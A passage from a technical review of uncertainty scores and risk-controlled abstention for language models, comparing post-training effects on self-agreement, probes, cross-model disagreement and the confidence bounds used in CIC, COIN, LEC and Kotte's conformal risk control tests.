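These shares can't be read directly as error rates under a strict threshold, because the cutoff was set for the best overall separation and not for a 5% target. They do show that errors that look certain are common, and two further results suggest that these errors aren't noise. First, the same errors tended to look certain under different prompts. For Llama on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap between prompts was 26%, against 5% for random samples of errors of the same size. Second, the model could be pushed to correct at least some of its errors by steering, which adds a learned vector to its activations to move it towards true answers. On TriviaQA, steering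 corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that the model had earlier answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions it had always got wrong.

The probability p in the formula therefore depends on the prompt as well as the question. A model can give the right answer almost every time under one wording and a wrong answer almost every time under another, and sampling again under the second wording won't reveal the conflict. Sampling under several wordings could reveal it in some cases, but the overlap between prompts suggests that many high-certainty errors would remain.

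### How post-training increases agreement

Language models first learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, a stage called post-training. This stage appears to weaken the link between agreement and accuracy.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the samples with how often its answer was right. Models without post-training were well calibrated when they answered directly. When about 70% of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If a model agreed with itself 70% of the time but was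 right only 60% of the time, lowering its probability for those answers would reduce the penalty, and training should make such an easy improvement. If this calibration were perfect, answers with p of at least 0.95 would be wrong at most 5% of the time, and few errors would have a semantic entropy of zero.

Post-training often made the models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the original, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Only the DPO version was badly calibrated.

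*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reached a matching result by counting how often ten samples all had the same meaning. Along a similar sequence of Mistral-based models, the share of questions with full agreement rose from 0% to 1.5% after fine-tuning on examples and to 4.0% after DPO. The increase was much larger in Qwen3-14B, from 1.0% before post-training to 28.5% after it. The effect varies a great deal with the model and the training method. The share was 5.5% for a post-trained Llama model and 0.5% for Tulu 3, whose developers used a different post-training recipe.

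In Liu's main test, on 790 questions that target common misconceptions, all ten samples had the same meaning for 40% of the questions. Every answer in that group has a semantic entropy of zero, so the AUROC of semantic entropy within the group is exactly 0.5. The entropy of the next-token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.60, because a model can be uncertain about individual words and still give the same answer each time. The 40% figure depends on the rule for deciding which answers match. Comparing pairs of adjacent words gives 40%, while comparing numerical representations of meaning gives 79%. The before-and-after comparisons are more reliable than either percentage, since they apply the same rule to both versions of a model.

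### Right answers with high uncertainty scores

The opposite mismatch occurs when a model usually, but not always, gives the right answer. If it is right on 70% of samples, a majority vote will nearly always be right, but ten samples will all agree only 3% of the time. The answer then has a higher semantic entropy than any error the model repeats every time.

Such answers make a strict target harder to reach even though they add no errors. In the 1,000-question example, 400 right answers are at the lowest uncertainty level. If 100 of them moved up to the medium level, the error rate at the lowest level would rise from 9.1% to 11.8%, and the acceptance ratio would fall from 4.3 to 3.2.

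Reasoning before answering can produce this pattern. When Nakkiran and colleagues had models without post-training work through school maths problems step by step, the most common final answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples. They attribute this to the model being unable to predict its own final answer until it has finished reasoning, which means the training pressure that keeps direct answers calibrated doesn't apply. The lower agreement does harm when it is uneven across questions and right answers rank below repeated errors. An equal drop on every question would do no harm, because a threshold uses only the order of the scores.

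Newer commercial models show both kinds of overlap, though agreement between samples still helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) took five samples per prompt from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and returned the most common answer. Right answers clustered at zero entropy, while wrong ones spread widely around 0.5. But the AUROC was only 0.68 on maths problems and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions, which the researchers attribute partly to majority votes that were right despite some disagreement. These figures are rough because the study used only 130 prompts.

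### Probes and second models

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well several scores separated right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's top answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

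| Score | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Correctness probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition of a repeated error. The researchers selected these errors because the samples agreed, so nearly all of them have an entropy close to zero, while some right answers score higher, which can push the AUROC below 0.5. The probe's result is more informative, because the probe still separates most repeated errors from right answers, but clearly less well than it does other errors. The model's activations for repeated errors therefore also look more like those for right answers.

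Simhi and colleagues found the same ordering of methods in *HACK*. Abstention rules based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on high-certainty errors, while a probe performed more evenly on both. Raising the share of high-certainty errors in the probe's training data to 65% further improved its results on them, but it still missed many.

A probe trained on labels from one subject may work less well on others. In the SciQ test, the AUROC on repeated errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73 when the probe was trained on TriviaQA instead. Reaching a 5% error rate on a new type of question therefore requires new labels for the probe as well as for the threshold.

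The method in the last row of the table runs the first model's answer through a second language model and applies another probe to the second model's activations. This helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This difference is especially useful because moving to a larger model did not reduce the number of repeated errors in Tan and colleagues' tests.

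A second model can also help, without labelled training data. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) took two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how far one model's answers differed in meaning from the others'. This adds evidence from outside the model, which combining several scores from its own outputs cannot do. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, the wrong ones differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did.

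With the same total number of samples, the cross-model score raised the average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. However, the error rate at 80% coverage fell only from 33.8% to 30.8%, still far above a 5% target. Across the question sets, the cross-model score gave a lower error rate than self-agreement alone at every level of coverage, with one exception. The method works best when a question has a single correct answer. On tasks such as summarization, models can disagree because many different versions are acceptable. The method also fails when the models have learned the same misconception from similar training data, because they then agree on the wrong answer.

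## Seven open models asked for a five percent error rate

When no threshold passes in a calibration run, that result alone isn't enough to tell whether the target is out of reach or the calibration set is too small. Dong and Shinnou's experiments include cases of both kinds, and their tables are detailed enough to tell some of them apart.

Their procedure, confidence-interval-based calibration (CIC), closely follows COIN (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025). With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA and a target error rate of 15%, COIN accepted 85% of the right answers, 36 percentage points more than an earlier method.

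### How CIC chooses a threshold

CIC returns the highest threshold whose upper confidence bound is within the target α. It tries every observed score as a threshold, from lowest to highest, and keeps the last one that passes. The bound depends on the number of accepted answers, n, and the number of wrong ones among them, k.

Dong and Shinnou tested two bounds. The Hoeffding bound adds a safety margin to the observed error rate:

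k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The margin depends on the number of accepted answers and the failure probability δ, but not on how many answers were wrong.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of exactly δ. At any higher error rate, so few errors would be even less likely. Software computes the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With no errors, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), because a model with error rate p gets all n answers right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

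Suppose a threshold accepts 200 answers and 4 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 2%. With δ at 5%, the Hoeffding bound is 10.7% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 4.5%, so only the second certifies a 5% target. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, and its margin is wide enough for error rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Rare errors vary much less from sample to sample. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact distribution of error counts, and it is never higher than the Hoeffding bound. (Variance-aware and betting-based bounds are other ways to avoid an overly wide margin.)

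The table shows how many accepted answers each bound needs to certify a 5% error rate with δ at 5%.

| Wrong answers among those accepted | Accepted answers needed, Clopper–Pearson | Accepted answers needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 600 |
| 1 | 93 | 639 |
| 5 | 208 | 787 |
| 10 | 336 | 958 |

The required number of accepted answers grows quickly as the observed error rate approaches the target. At an observed rate of 4%, Clopper–Pearson requires about 1,350 accepted answers and Hoeffding about 15,000. The calibration set must be larger still, because the threshold rejects part of it. If a threshold accepts 4% of questions, getting 59 accepted answers takes 1,475 calibration questions.

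### Failures in 100 splits

The seven models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they are old and small by the standards of late 2026. Dong and Shinnou ran them on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA. They split each question set at random into equal calibration and test halves, repeated this 100 times, and counted a split as a failure whenever no threshold passed.

*CIC* gives neither δ nor the number of questions. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) tested the same seven models in *LEC* on 10,000 CommonsenseQA questions and 8,000 TriviaQA questions, with δ at 5%. Where both papers report how much a Clopper–Pearson threshold accepts at a 5% target, the figures agree to within a percentage point. *CIC* therefore probably had about 5,000 calibration questions for CommonsenseQA and 4,000 for TriviaQA. The variation in base error rates between splits also fits these sizes.

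The table gives the failures out of 100 at a 5% target.

| Model | CommonsenseQA: base error rate | Hoeffding failures | Clopper–Pearson failures | TriviaQA: base error rate | Hoeffding failures | Clopper–Pearson failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.9% | 100 | 34 | 16.3% | 100 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 89 | 0 | 12.5% | 100 | 4 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 7 | 0 | 11.8% | 100 | 0 |
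| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | 100 | 100 | 16.9% | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 100 | 0 | 11.5% | 52 | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 100 | 86 | 11.6% | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 19 | 0 | 8.8% | 100 | 0 |

Over all 1,400 runs, the Hoeffding bound failed 83% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson bound 26%.

The TriviaQA base error rates look too low. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a sentence-similarity program scored it at 0.6 or more against the reference answer, whereas COIN required 0.7. Phillips and colleagues, who used a language model as the judge, measured TriviaQA error rates of 28% to 48% for models of similar size. Stricter grading would probably have produced more failures.

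### When the choice of bound decides the result

Qwen2.5-14B failed on TriviaQA in all 100 splits with the Hoeffding bound and in none with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The answers and scores were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of bound.

The Clopper–Pearson thresholds accepted roughly 60% of the questions, and 4.0% of the accepted test answers were wrong. In a calibration half of 4,000 questions, 60% is about 2,400 accepted answers. The Hoeffding margin for that many answers is 2.5 percentage points, so the observed error rate can be at most 2.5% to meet the 5% target. Clopper–Pearson allows an observed rate of about 4.2%. Passing the Hoeffding test with an observed rate of 4% would require 15,000 accepted answers, or about 25,000 calibration questions.

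Three other combinations also went from 100 failures to none: Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, and OpenChat-3.5 and Vicuna-13B on TriviaQA.

COIN had less data for TriviaQA, with 1,000 of the 2,000 questions used for calibration. Wang and colleagues also tried calibrating on only a tenth of the data, or 200 questions, and report that the test error rate stayed below the target on average. That is reassuring about safety, but it doesn't show how often a strict target was out of reach, since a rule that answers nothing also makes no errors. With 200 questions, Hoeffding's bound can't certify a 5% target even if every answer is right.

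Dong and Shinnou made a similar check with Qwen2.5-3B on CommonsenseQA, using a 10% error target and reducing the calibration share from 50% to 10%. Between 91.9% and 92.9% of the accepted answers were right throughout. This is only weak evidence about a 5% target, because Clopper–Pearson requires just 29 error-free answers for a 10% target, and Dong and Shinnou don't report how coverage changed.

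*COIN* reports one result that seems to favour Hoeffding. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at a 25% target, Hoeffding accepted 92% of the right answers, compared with 79% for Clopper–Pearson. The bounds alone can't produce this difference, because every threshold that passes under Hoeffding also passes under Clopper–Pearson. The scoring may explain part of it. *COIN* counts a trial as zero if the test error rate exceeds the target, which penalizes Clopper–Pearson more because it runs closer to the target.

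### Equal base error rates, opposite results

The base error rate alone doesn't determine whether calibration succeeds. Under Clopper–Pearson, calibration failed for Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA in 99 of 100 splits, but never failed for Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA. Their base error rates were almost the same, 16.9% and 16.8%, so to reach a 5% error rate, both must accept correct answers at nearly four times the rate of incorrect ones. Calibration also never failed for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, though its base error rate was 27.1%.

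Vicuna-7B had about 4,000 calibration questions and Qwen2.5-14B about 5,000, a difference far too small to explain the contrast between 0 failures and 99. The remaining explanation is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, although the two cases also differ in question type and grading.

They may also differ in the type of score. Dong and Shinnou name semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, as their main score. LEC used semantic entropy only for TriviaQA. For CommonsenseQA, it used the entropy of the answer options' probabilities. Since CIC's CommonsenseQA results are so close to LEC's, CIC may have used option probabilities there too. Semantic entropy produces many tied scores, which are rare with option probabilities.

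The one TriviaQA split in which Vicuna-7B got a threshold gives a rough idea of its true error rate. That threshold accepted a little over 1,000 answers in the calibration half. To pass with δ at 5%, no more than about 3.9% of them could be wrong. In the test half, 5.7% were wrong. The error rate over both halves was about 4.8%, and with some 2,200 accepted answers, that is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 6%. The 99 failures show only that the error rate is too close to 5% for 4,000 calibration questions to establish whether any threshold meets the target.

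LEC's results complicate this reading. One of its rules needs an observed error rate only slightly below 5%, so it should pass in many splits if Vicuna-7B's overall error rate on TriviaQA is 4.8%. Yet LEC lists no threshold for that model and dataset at the 5% target. The answers or the labels may differ between the two papers.

### Thresholds that pass by luck

Under Clopper–Pearson, the procedure failed to certify a 5% error rate for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA in 86 of 100 splits. In the 14 splits where it did certify that rate, the test error rate averaged 5.5%.

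Some of this excess comes from reusing the same questions in every split. If few of the errors fall in the calibration half, more of them must fall in the test half. The passing thresholds accepted only about 140 to 200 calibration answers, of which at most about 2% could be wrong. Averaging that with the 5.5% in the test half gives a rate a little below 4% over the whole question set. A developer who calibrated on one set and then used the threshold on entirely new questions would not see this effect, so 5.5% may overstate the true error rate of these thresholds.

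The excess is also compatible with CIC's guarantee. With δ at 5%, up to 5 calibration sets in 100 may produce a threshold that misses the target, and a set that produces no threshold counts as a success. If only 14 sets in 100 produce a threshold, 5 of those 14 thresholds could miss the target without violating the guarantee. A developer who gets a threshold when most calibration sets produce none therefore has much less than 95% assurance that it meets the target.

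The algorithm also does not match the proof. The theorem covers K thresholds that the developer fixes in advance, each tested with a failure probability of δ/K, but the printed algorithm tests every observed score at the full δ. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which allows the full δ at each step only if testing stops at the first failure. Their algorithm continues to the last score and keeps the highest threshold that passes.

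Each additional test is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the true error rate is just above 5% at every threshold, and a procedure tests only two thresholds, one that accepts 59 answers and one that accepts 93. The first passes if there are no errors, and the second passes if there is at most one. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 7.5%. CIC may test thousands of scores. Dong and Shinnou acknowledge that the exact guarantee applies most cleanly to a grid chosen in advance.

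COIN avoids this by accepting a threshold only if every stricter one also passes, but the rule as printed can fail to return any threshold. If no scores are tied, the strictest threshold accepts a single answer. Even if that answer is right, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate is 95%, so the rule stops there. The rule can still work when scores are tied, since a large group of answers with zero semantic entropy may pass together. But COIN also reports thresholds for scores based on option probabilities, so its experiments must have used a version of the rule that the paper doesn't describe.

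A sound version would fix the first threshold in advance so that it accepts a few hundred answers, then loosen it step by step and stop at the first threshold that fails the test. The alternative is to fix all K thresholds in advance and correct for the extra tests by replacing δ with δ/K. With 100 thresholds, Clopper–Pearson then requires 149 error-free answers instead of 59, and Hoeffding requires 1,521 instead of 600.

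Either correction makes passing harder, so a procedure with a valid guarantee would, if anything, fail more often than CIC's counts show. Successes in borderline cases such as Vicuna-13B are more doubtful than the failures.

### Whether the limit lies in the model and the score

Dong and Shinnou call an unattainable target "an intrinsic limitation of the underlying model quality and uncertainty discriminability". Four combinations contradict this, because changing the bound reduced their failures from 100 to none. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more accurately that the model and score can't certify the target "with the available calibration data".

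The 5% target is most likely to be truly unattainable for Vicuna-7B on CommonsenseQA. The model failed in every split under both bounds, and LEC's less cautious rule found no threshold either. Even at a 10% target, Clopper–Pearson failed in 66 splits. The model's base error rate is 41%, so to meet the 5% target, the score would have to separate right answers from wrong ones far better than it does for most of these models.

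The 100 failures don't rule out a small group of reliable answers that CIC could not find. With 5,000 calibration questions, CIC cannot certify a threshold that accepts fewer than 59 answers (about 1.2%), even if all of them are correct. However, a system that answered only 1% of questions would have little practical use.

To show that a target is unattainable, a developer needs a lower confidence bound, a value that the true error rate is very unlikely to be below. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the strictest threshold accepted 440 answers, 40 of them wrong. The lower Clopper–Pearson bound on that error rate is 6.9%, which is good evidence that this threshold misses a 5% target. The looser thresholds in the example have even higher error rates. If 5% lies between the lower and upper bounds, the result is inconclusive, and more calibration questions could still produce a usable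 threshold. For scores without ties, this test works only down to some minimum coverage, because no finite sample can rule out a tiny group of reliable answers at the lowest scores.

CIC computes only upper bounds, so it reports a risk level as unattainable even when the level is merely uncertified. More calibration data or a tighter bound can help in that case, but if the level is truly unattainable, only a different score or model can help.

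### Controlling the error rate on average

A developer could also accept a weaker guarantee. CIC is designed to limit the error rate of the particular threshold it returns, with a failure probability of δ. LEC (linear expectation constraints) is designed to keep the error rate below the target on average over possible calibration sets. Some sets may therefore produce a threshold with an error rate above 5%, as long as lower error rates from other sets keep the average below 5%.

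At a 5% target, LEC adds 0.95 for every wrong answer that a threshold accepts and subtracts 0.05 for every right one. The threshold passes if the total is −1 or lower. This is the same as requiring

n ≥ (k + 1) / α,

so it takes 20 accepted answers if none are wrong, 40 if one is wrong and 220 if ten are wrong. The corresponding numbers for Clopper–Pearson are 59, 93 and 336. The extra 1 allows for the next question, which the model might get wrong. A wrong answer adds at most 0.95 to the total, and a slightly smaller correction based on that figure, which appears in a later method, brings the minimum down to 19.

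The weaker guarantee helped in some cases. In the LEC paper, Wang and colleagues used it to find thresholds for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at a 5% target, where neither confidence bound gave any. However, those thresholds accepted only 5.4% of the correct answers. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, the share of correct answers accepted rose from 62% with Clopper–Pearson to 72% with the weaker guarantee. Vicuna-7B still had no threshold on either question set.

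LEC also tested Llama 3.1 70B. On TriviaQA, the model's base error rate was already slightly below 5%, so even the Clopper–Pearson rule accepted 99% of its right answers. On CommonsenseQA, the same rule accepted 63%, slightly less than the 66% it accepted for each of the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B and OpenChat-3.5. LEC also plotted errors against uncertainty on CommonsenseQA for the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both models gave wrong answers at nearly every level of the uncertainty score.

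Better uncertainty scores made a clearer difference at a stricter target of 2%. With the 70-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, LEC accepted 76% of the correct answers when it computed semantic entropy from 5 samples, 87% with 10 and 89% with 20. It accepted 94% when it used a score that measures how similar 10 samples are to one another.

Combining two models gave little improvement over the better one alone. The researchers sent CommonsenseQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B whenever Qwen2.5-3B's uncertainty score was too high. At a 5% target error rate, the pair answered 1,610 questions correctly, compared with 1,579 for Llama alone and 965 for Qwen alone.

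In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) measured how often the error rate exceeds the target under the weaker guarantee. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a 15% target on CoQA, which has conversational questions about a passage, and MedMCQA, which has medical multiple-choice questions. Under LEC's rule, the test error rate exceeded the target in 18% to 27% of splits, depending on the model and question set. With Clopper–Pearson, it exceeded the target in 1% to 3% of splits. A rule that used the observed error rate without correction exceeded the target in 61% to 72%.

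LEC's guarantee is also false as stated. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, gives a constructed counterexample with 25 calibration answers and a 20% target, where the exact average error rate is 20.8%. The original proof treats the calibration questions and the next question as interchangeable, although only the calibration questions determined the threshold. That step can be justified when loosening the threshold can only increase the total, but in LEC each right answer lowers the total and each wrong one raises it.

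The repaired method starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and then tries only a limited number of looser ones. This can sharply reduce the share of questions answered. On TriviaQA with a 20% target, LEC's rule answered 35% of the questions with Qwen2.5-7B, while the less restrictive of two repaired versions answered 0.4%. With Qwen2.5-32B the figures were 64% and 39%. The researchers also ran two versions of Learn then Test, an established approach that, like CIC, guarantees a low error rate with high probability. These answered more questions than the repaired method in 51 of 60 comparisons, so the repaired method's weaker guarantee usually gave no gain in coverage.

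Lin and Dong's own method, A-CRC-QA, has an even weaker guarantee, which covers only the average error rate and holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. It applies nearly the same condition as LEC, but a threshold passes only if all stricter ones do too. At a 5% target, Lin and Dong found no passing threshold in 16% of splits on CoQA and 22% on MedMCQA. Average coverage was 11.6% and 9.8%, respectively.

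They attribute such failures to the model and the score, much as Dong and Shinnou do, but another of their experiments points to the amount of calibration data. At a 15% target on CoQA, 8% of splits had no threshold when they used 100 calibration questions, and none failed when they used 1,000 with the same models and scores.

The rule as printed can't produce these figures, so they should be treated with caution. If no scores are tied, the strictest threshold accepts one answer. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target, even if that answer is right, it lowers the average total by only 0.00005, while the correction adds 0.00095. The sum is above zero, so the strictest threshold fails, and every looser one fails with it. The same happens for any target below about one half. MedMCQA's scores are continuous, so all its splits should have failed, but only 22% did. The experiments must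 have included a restriction the paper leaves out, such as a minimum number of accepted answers.

The results are also inconsistent for a version of the method without the requirement on stricter thresholds. This version is almost identical to LEC's rule, yet on CoQA it exceeded the 15% target in 65% of splits, compared with an average of 25.5% for LEC. Its results look more like those of the rule with no correction. The 16% and 22% can't be compared with CIC's failure counts until the actual procedure is known.

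## 716 tests of extraction, classification and question answering

Dong and Shinnou tested two question sets in which every answer was either right or wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, ran a similar calibration procedure with six scores on eight datasets, including tasks where an output can be partly right.

The six open-weight models, which date from 2024 and 2025, are Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. In three of the datasets, the model picks out names, such as those of people and places, from news articles (CoNLL), Wikipedia (Few-NERD) and social media (WNUT). TriviaQA and NQ Open (a version of Natural Questions) consist of open questions. Two more datasets contain science and humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the last one, JSON-Extract, the model copies facts from a document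 into named fields.

The tests use average loss in place of the error rate. For open and multiple-choice questions, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For extraction, it is one minus the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct items divided by the sum of the number the model listed and the number it should have listed. If a text contains four names and the model lists three, two of them correctly, F1 is 4/7 and the loss is 0.43.

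Kotte used 60% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing. Some scores apply only to certain tasks or models, which leaves 179 combinations of model, dataset and score. Testing each combination at four targets (5%, 10%, 15% and 20%) gives 716 tests. Kotte ran each test with three confidence bounds and a failure probability δ of 10%.

### The least abstention any score needs

Let μ be the average loss when the system answers everything. For answers that are right or wrong, μ is the base error rate, written π in the earlier formulas. Suppose the system answers a share p of the inputs and meets the target α. The answered inputs then contribute at most αp to the average loss. Each of the others has a loss of at most 1, so together they contribute at most 1 − p. Therefore μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and rearranging gives

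share of abstentions = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

On CoNLL, the 72B model has an average loss of 0.24. To meet a 10% target, it must abstain on at least (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 15.6% of the texts. The 3B model has an average loss of 0.42 and must abstain on at least 35.6%. The same formula explains why 264 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example had to go unanswered even with a perfect score.

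The formula, which Kotte calls an "impossibility result" and recommends as a test of feasibility before any calibration, only sets a minimum amount of abstention. A rule with a perfect score could meet any target by accepting only right answers, as long as the model gives some. In Dong and Shinnou's tests, for example, Clopper–Pearson always certified a 5% target for Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, despite a base error rate of 16.8%. The formula requires that model to abstain on only 12.4% of questions.

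Kotte distinguishes two reasons why the actual minimum abstention rate can be much higher than the formula's. The first is partial losses. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 25%, the formula gives a minimum of one third, but even with a perfect score the system must abstain on half of the inputs. This gap is zero when answers are either right or wrong. The second reason is imperfect ordering. Kotte proves that if the score is unrelated to the loss, only a system that answers nothing can meet a target below μ. A failure to certify a target below μ therefore needs a further explanation, which could be poor ordering, too little calibration data, or a search that misses a workable threshold.

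### Three bounds and what they certified

The first bound is a slightly more conservative version of Hoeffding's, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), so its margins at a 10% failure probability equal the earlier ones at 5%.

The second, the empirical Bernstein bound, takes the variance of the losses into account. With n accepted answers, an average loss of r and a variance of s², it is

r + √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

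When nearly all losses are zero, s² is small and the middle term is close to zero. The last term doesn't depend on the losses and shrinks quickly as n grows.

The third bound treats certification as a series of bets that the true average loss is below α. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets a fraction κ of the current wealth, at most one half, on each accepted answer. An answer with loss r multiplies the wealth by 1 + κ(α − r). If the true average loss is α or more, the wealth is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Reaching 10 units certifies the threshold at a 10% failure probability. With a 5% target and the maximum bet, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525, so it takes about 26 right answers to make up for one wrong one. The bets depend on earlier losses, so the order of the answers matters. Kotte tries 22 orders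 fixed in advance and keeps the lowest final wealth. The method comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), which shows that such bounds adapt to data with low variance or a lopsided distribution.

The next table shows how many accepted answers each bound needs if none contains an error. Clopper–Pearson needs the fewest, but Kotte did not use it. It applies only to outcomes that are either right or wrong, so it can't handle the partial losses in extraction.

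| Target | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 141 | 95 | 45 |
| 10% | 150 | 71 | 49 | 22 |
| 15% | 67 | 48 | 33 | 15 |
| 20% | 38 | 36 | 26 | 11 |

The Hoeffding bound certified a threshold in 51 of the 716 tests, the Bernstein bound in 72 and the betting bound in 80. No certified threshold had an error rate above its target on the test data. The counts below are in the order Hoeffding / Bernstein / betting.

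| Task (number of combinations) | 5% target | 10% target | 15% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name extraction (81) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Open questions (40) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Multiple choice (36) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| JSON extraction (22) | 0 / 9 / 12 | 9 / 17 / 19 | 18 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 20 / 21 |

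JSON extraction accounts for 72 of the 80 betting certificates and for every certificate at the 5% and 10% targets. The average loss on this task was 3.3%, so most models could meet most of the targets without abstaining. Kotte notes that the documents follow templates, which may make them unusually easy.

At the other extreme, the models got 80% of NQ Open questions wrong on average, and no threshold passed even at a 20% error target. The best score ranked answers about as well on NQ Open (AUROC 0.81) as on JSON extraction (0.82), so the base error rate explains most of the difference in results. To reach a 20% error rate on NQ Open, a threshold would have to accept correct answers at 16 times the rate it accepts wrong ones.

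Some of the zeros reflect a shortage of data. Hoeffding needs 600 error-free answers to certify a 5% target, but JSON-Extract has only 600 examples, and 360 of them were used for calibration. Hoeffding therefore could not have succeeded there with any model or score. The same is true of the two MMLU sets, which had 240 calibration questions each. When Kotte calibrated on only 10% of each dataset, Hoeffding certified 1.1% of tests and betting certified 4.2%. With 70% of the data, they certified 7.5% and 11.9%. Hoeffding–Bentkus, a tighter bound from the same family as Hoeffding, certified 94 of the original 716 tests.

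Bernstein loses its advantage at looser targets, where the losses on accepted answers vary more and its last term still adds to the margin. At a 30% target, Hoeffding certified 42 of the 179 combinations, the betting method certified 41 and Bernstein certified 35.

### Better scores and larger models

The scores differed greatly in how well they separated good outputs from bad ones. The next table gives the AUROC of the four general-purpose scores, averaged over the models. Token margin is the average gap in log probability between the two most likely tokens. Self-consistency is the share of ten samples that match the model's main answer.

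| Dataset | Token margin | Average log probability | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Few-NERD | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| WNUT | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| NQ Open | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| MMLU science | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MMLU humanities | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
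| JSON-Extract | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The other two scores measure agreement between samples on individual names or fields. They did slightly worse than self-consistency on names and about the same on JSON.

Semantic entropy performs close to chance on every dataset except JSON-Extract, far worse than in other studies. Kotte attributes this to the grouping step, which grouped only answers that matched exactly, and warns against judging semantic entropy itself by this result. The explanation is plausible for open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers. It's less convincing for MMLU, where each question has only four possible answers, unless the samples also contained other text.

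Larger models made fewer errors. Averaged over the datasets, the loss was 49% for Qwen2.5 3B, 43% for 7B and 36% for 14B. But even the 72B model's average loss was above 10% on everything except JSON extraction, ranging from 17% on MMLU humanities to 70% on NQ Open.

By the abstention formula, the 72B model needed to abstain on only 15.6% of the CoNLL texts to reach a 10% loss, yet no threshold passed. Kotte took no repeated samples from this model, so only the first two scores were available, and on CoNLL both had an average AUROC of 0.54. The model first passed at a 25% target, just above its average loss of 24%, which is roughly what one would expect from a score with almost no information about which outputs are wrong.

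### Merging scores

Kotte also trained a logistic regression to combine the scores, using labelled data separate from the calibration set. The combined score had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 23 of 34 model-dataset pairs, but the average gain was only 0.004. In the worst case, with very little training data, the AUROC fell by 0.154.

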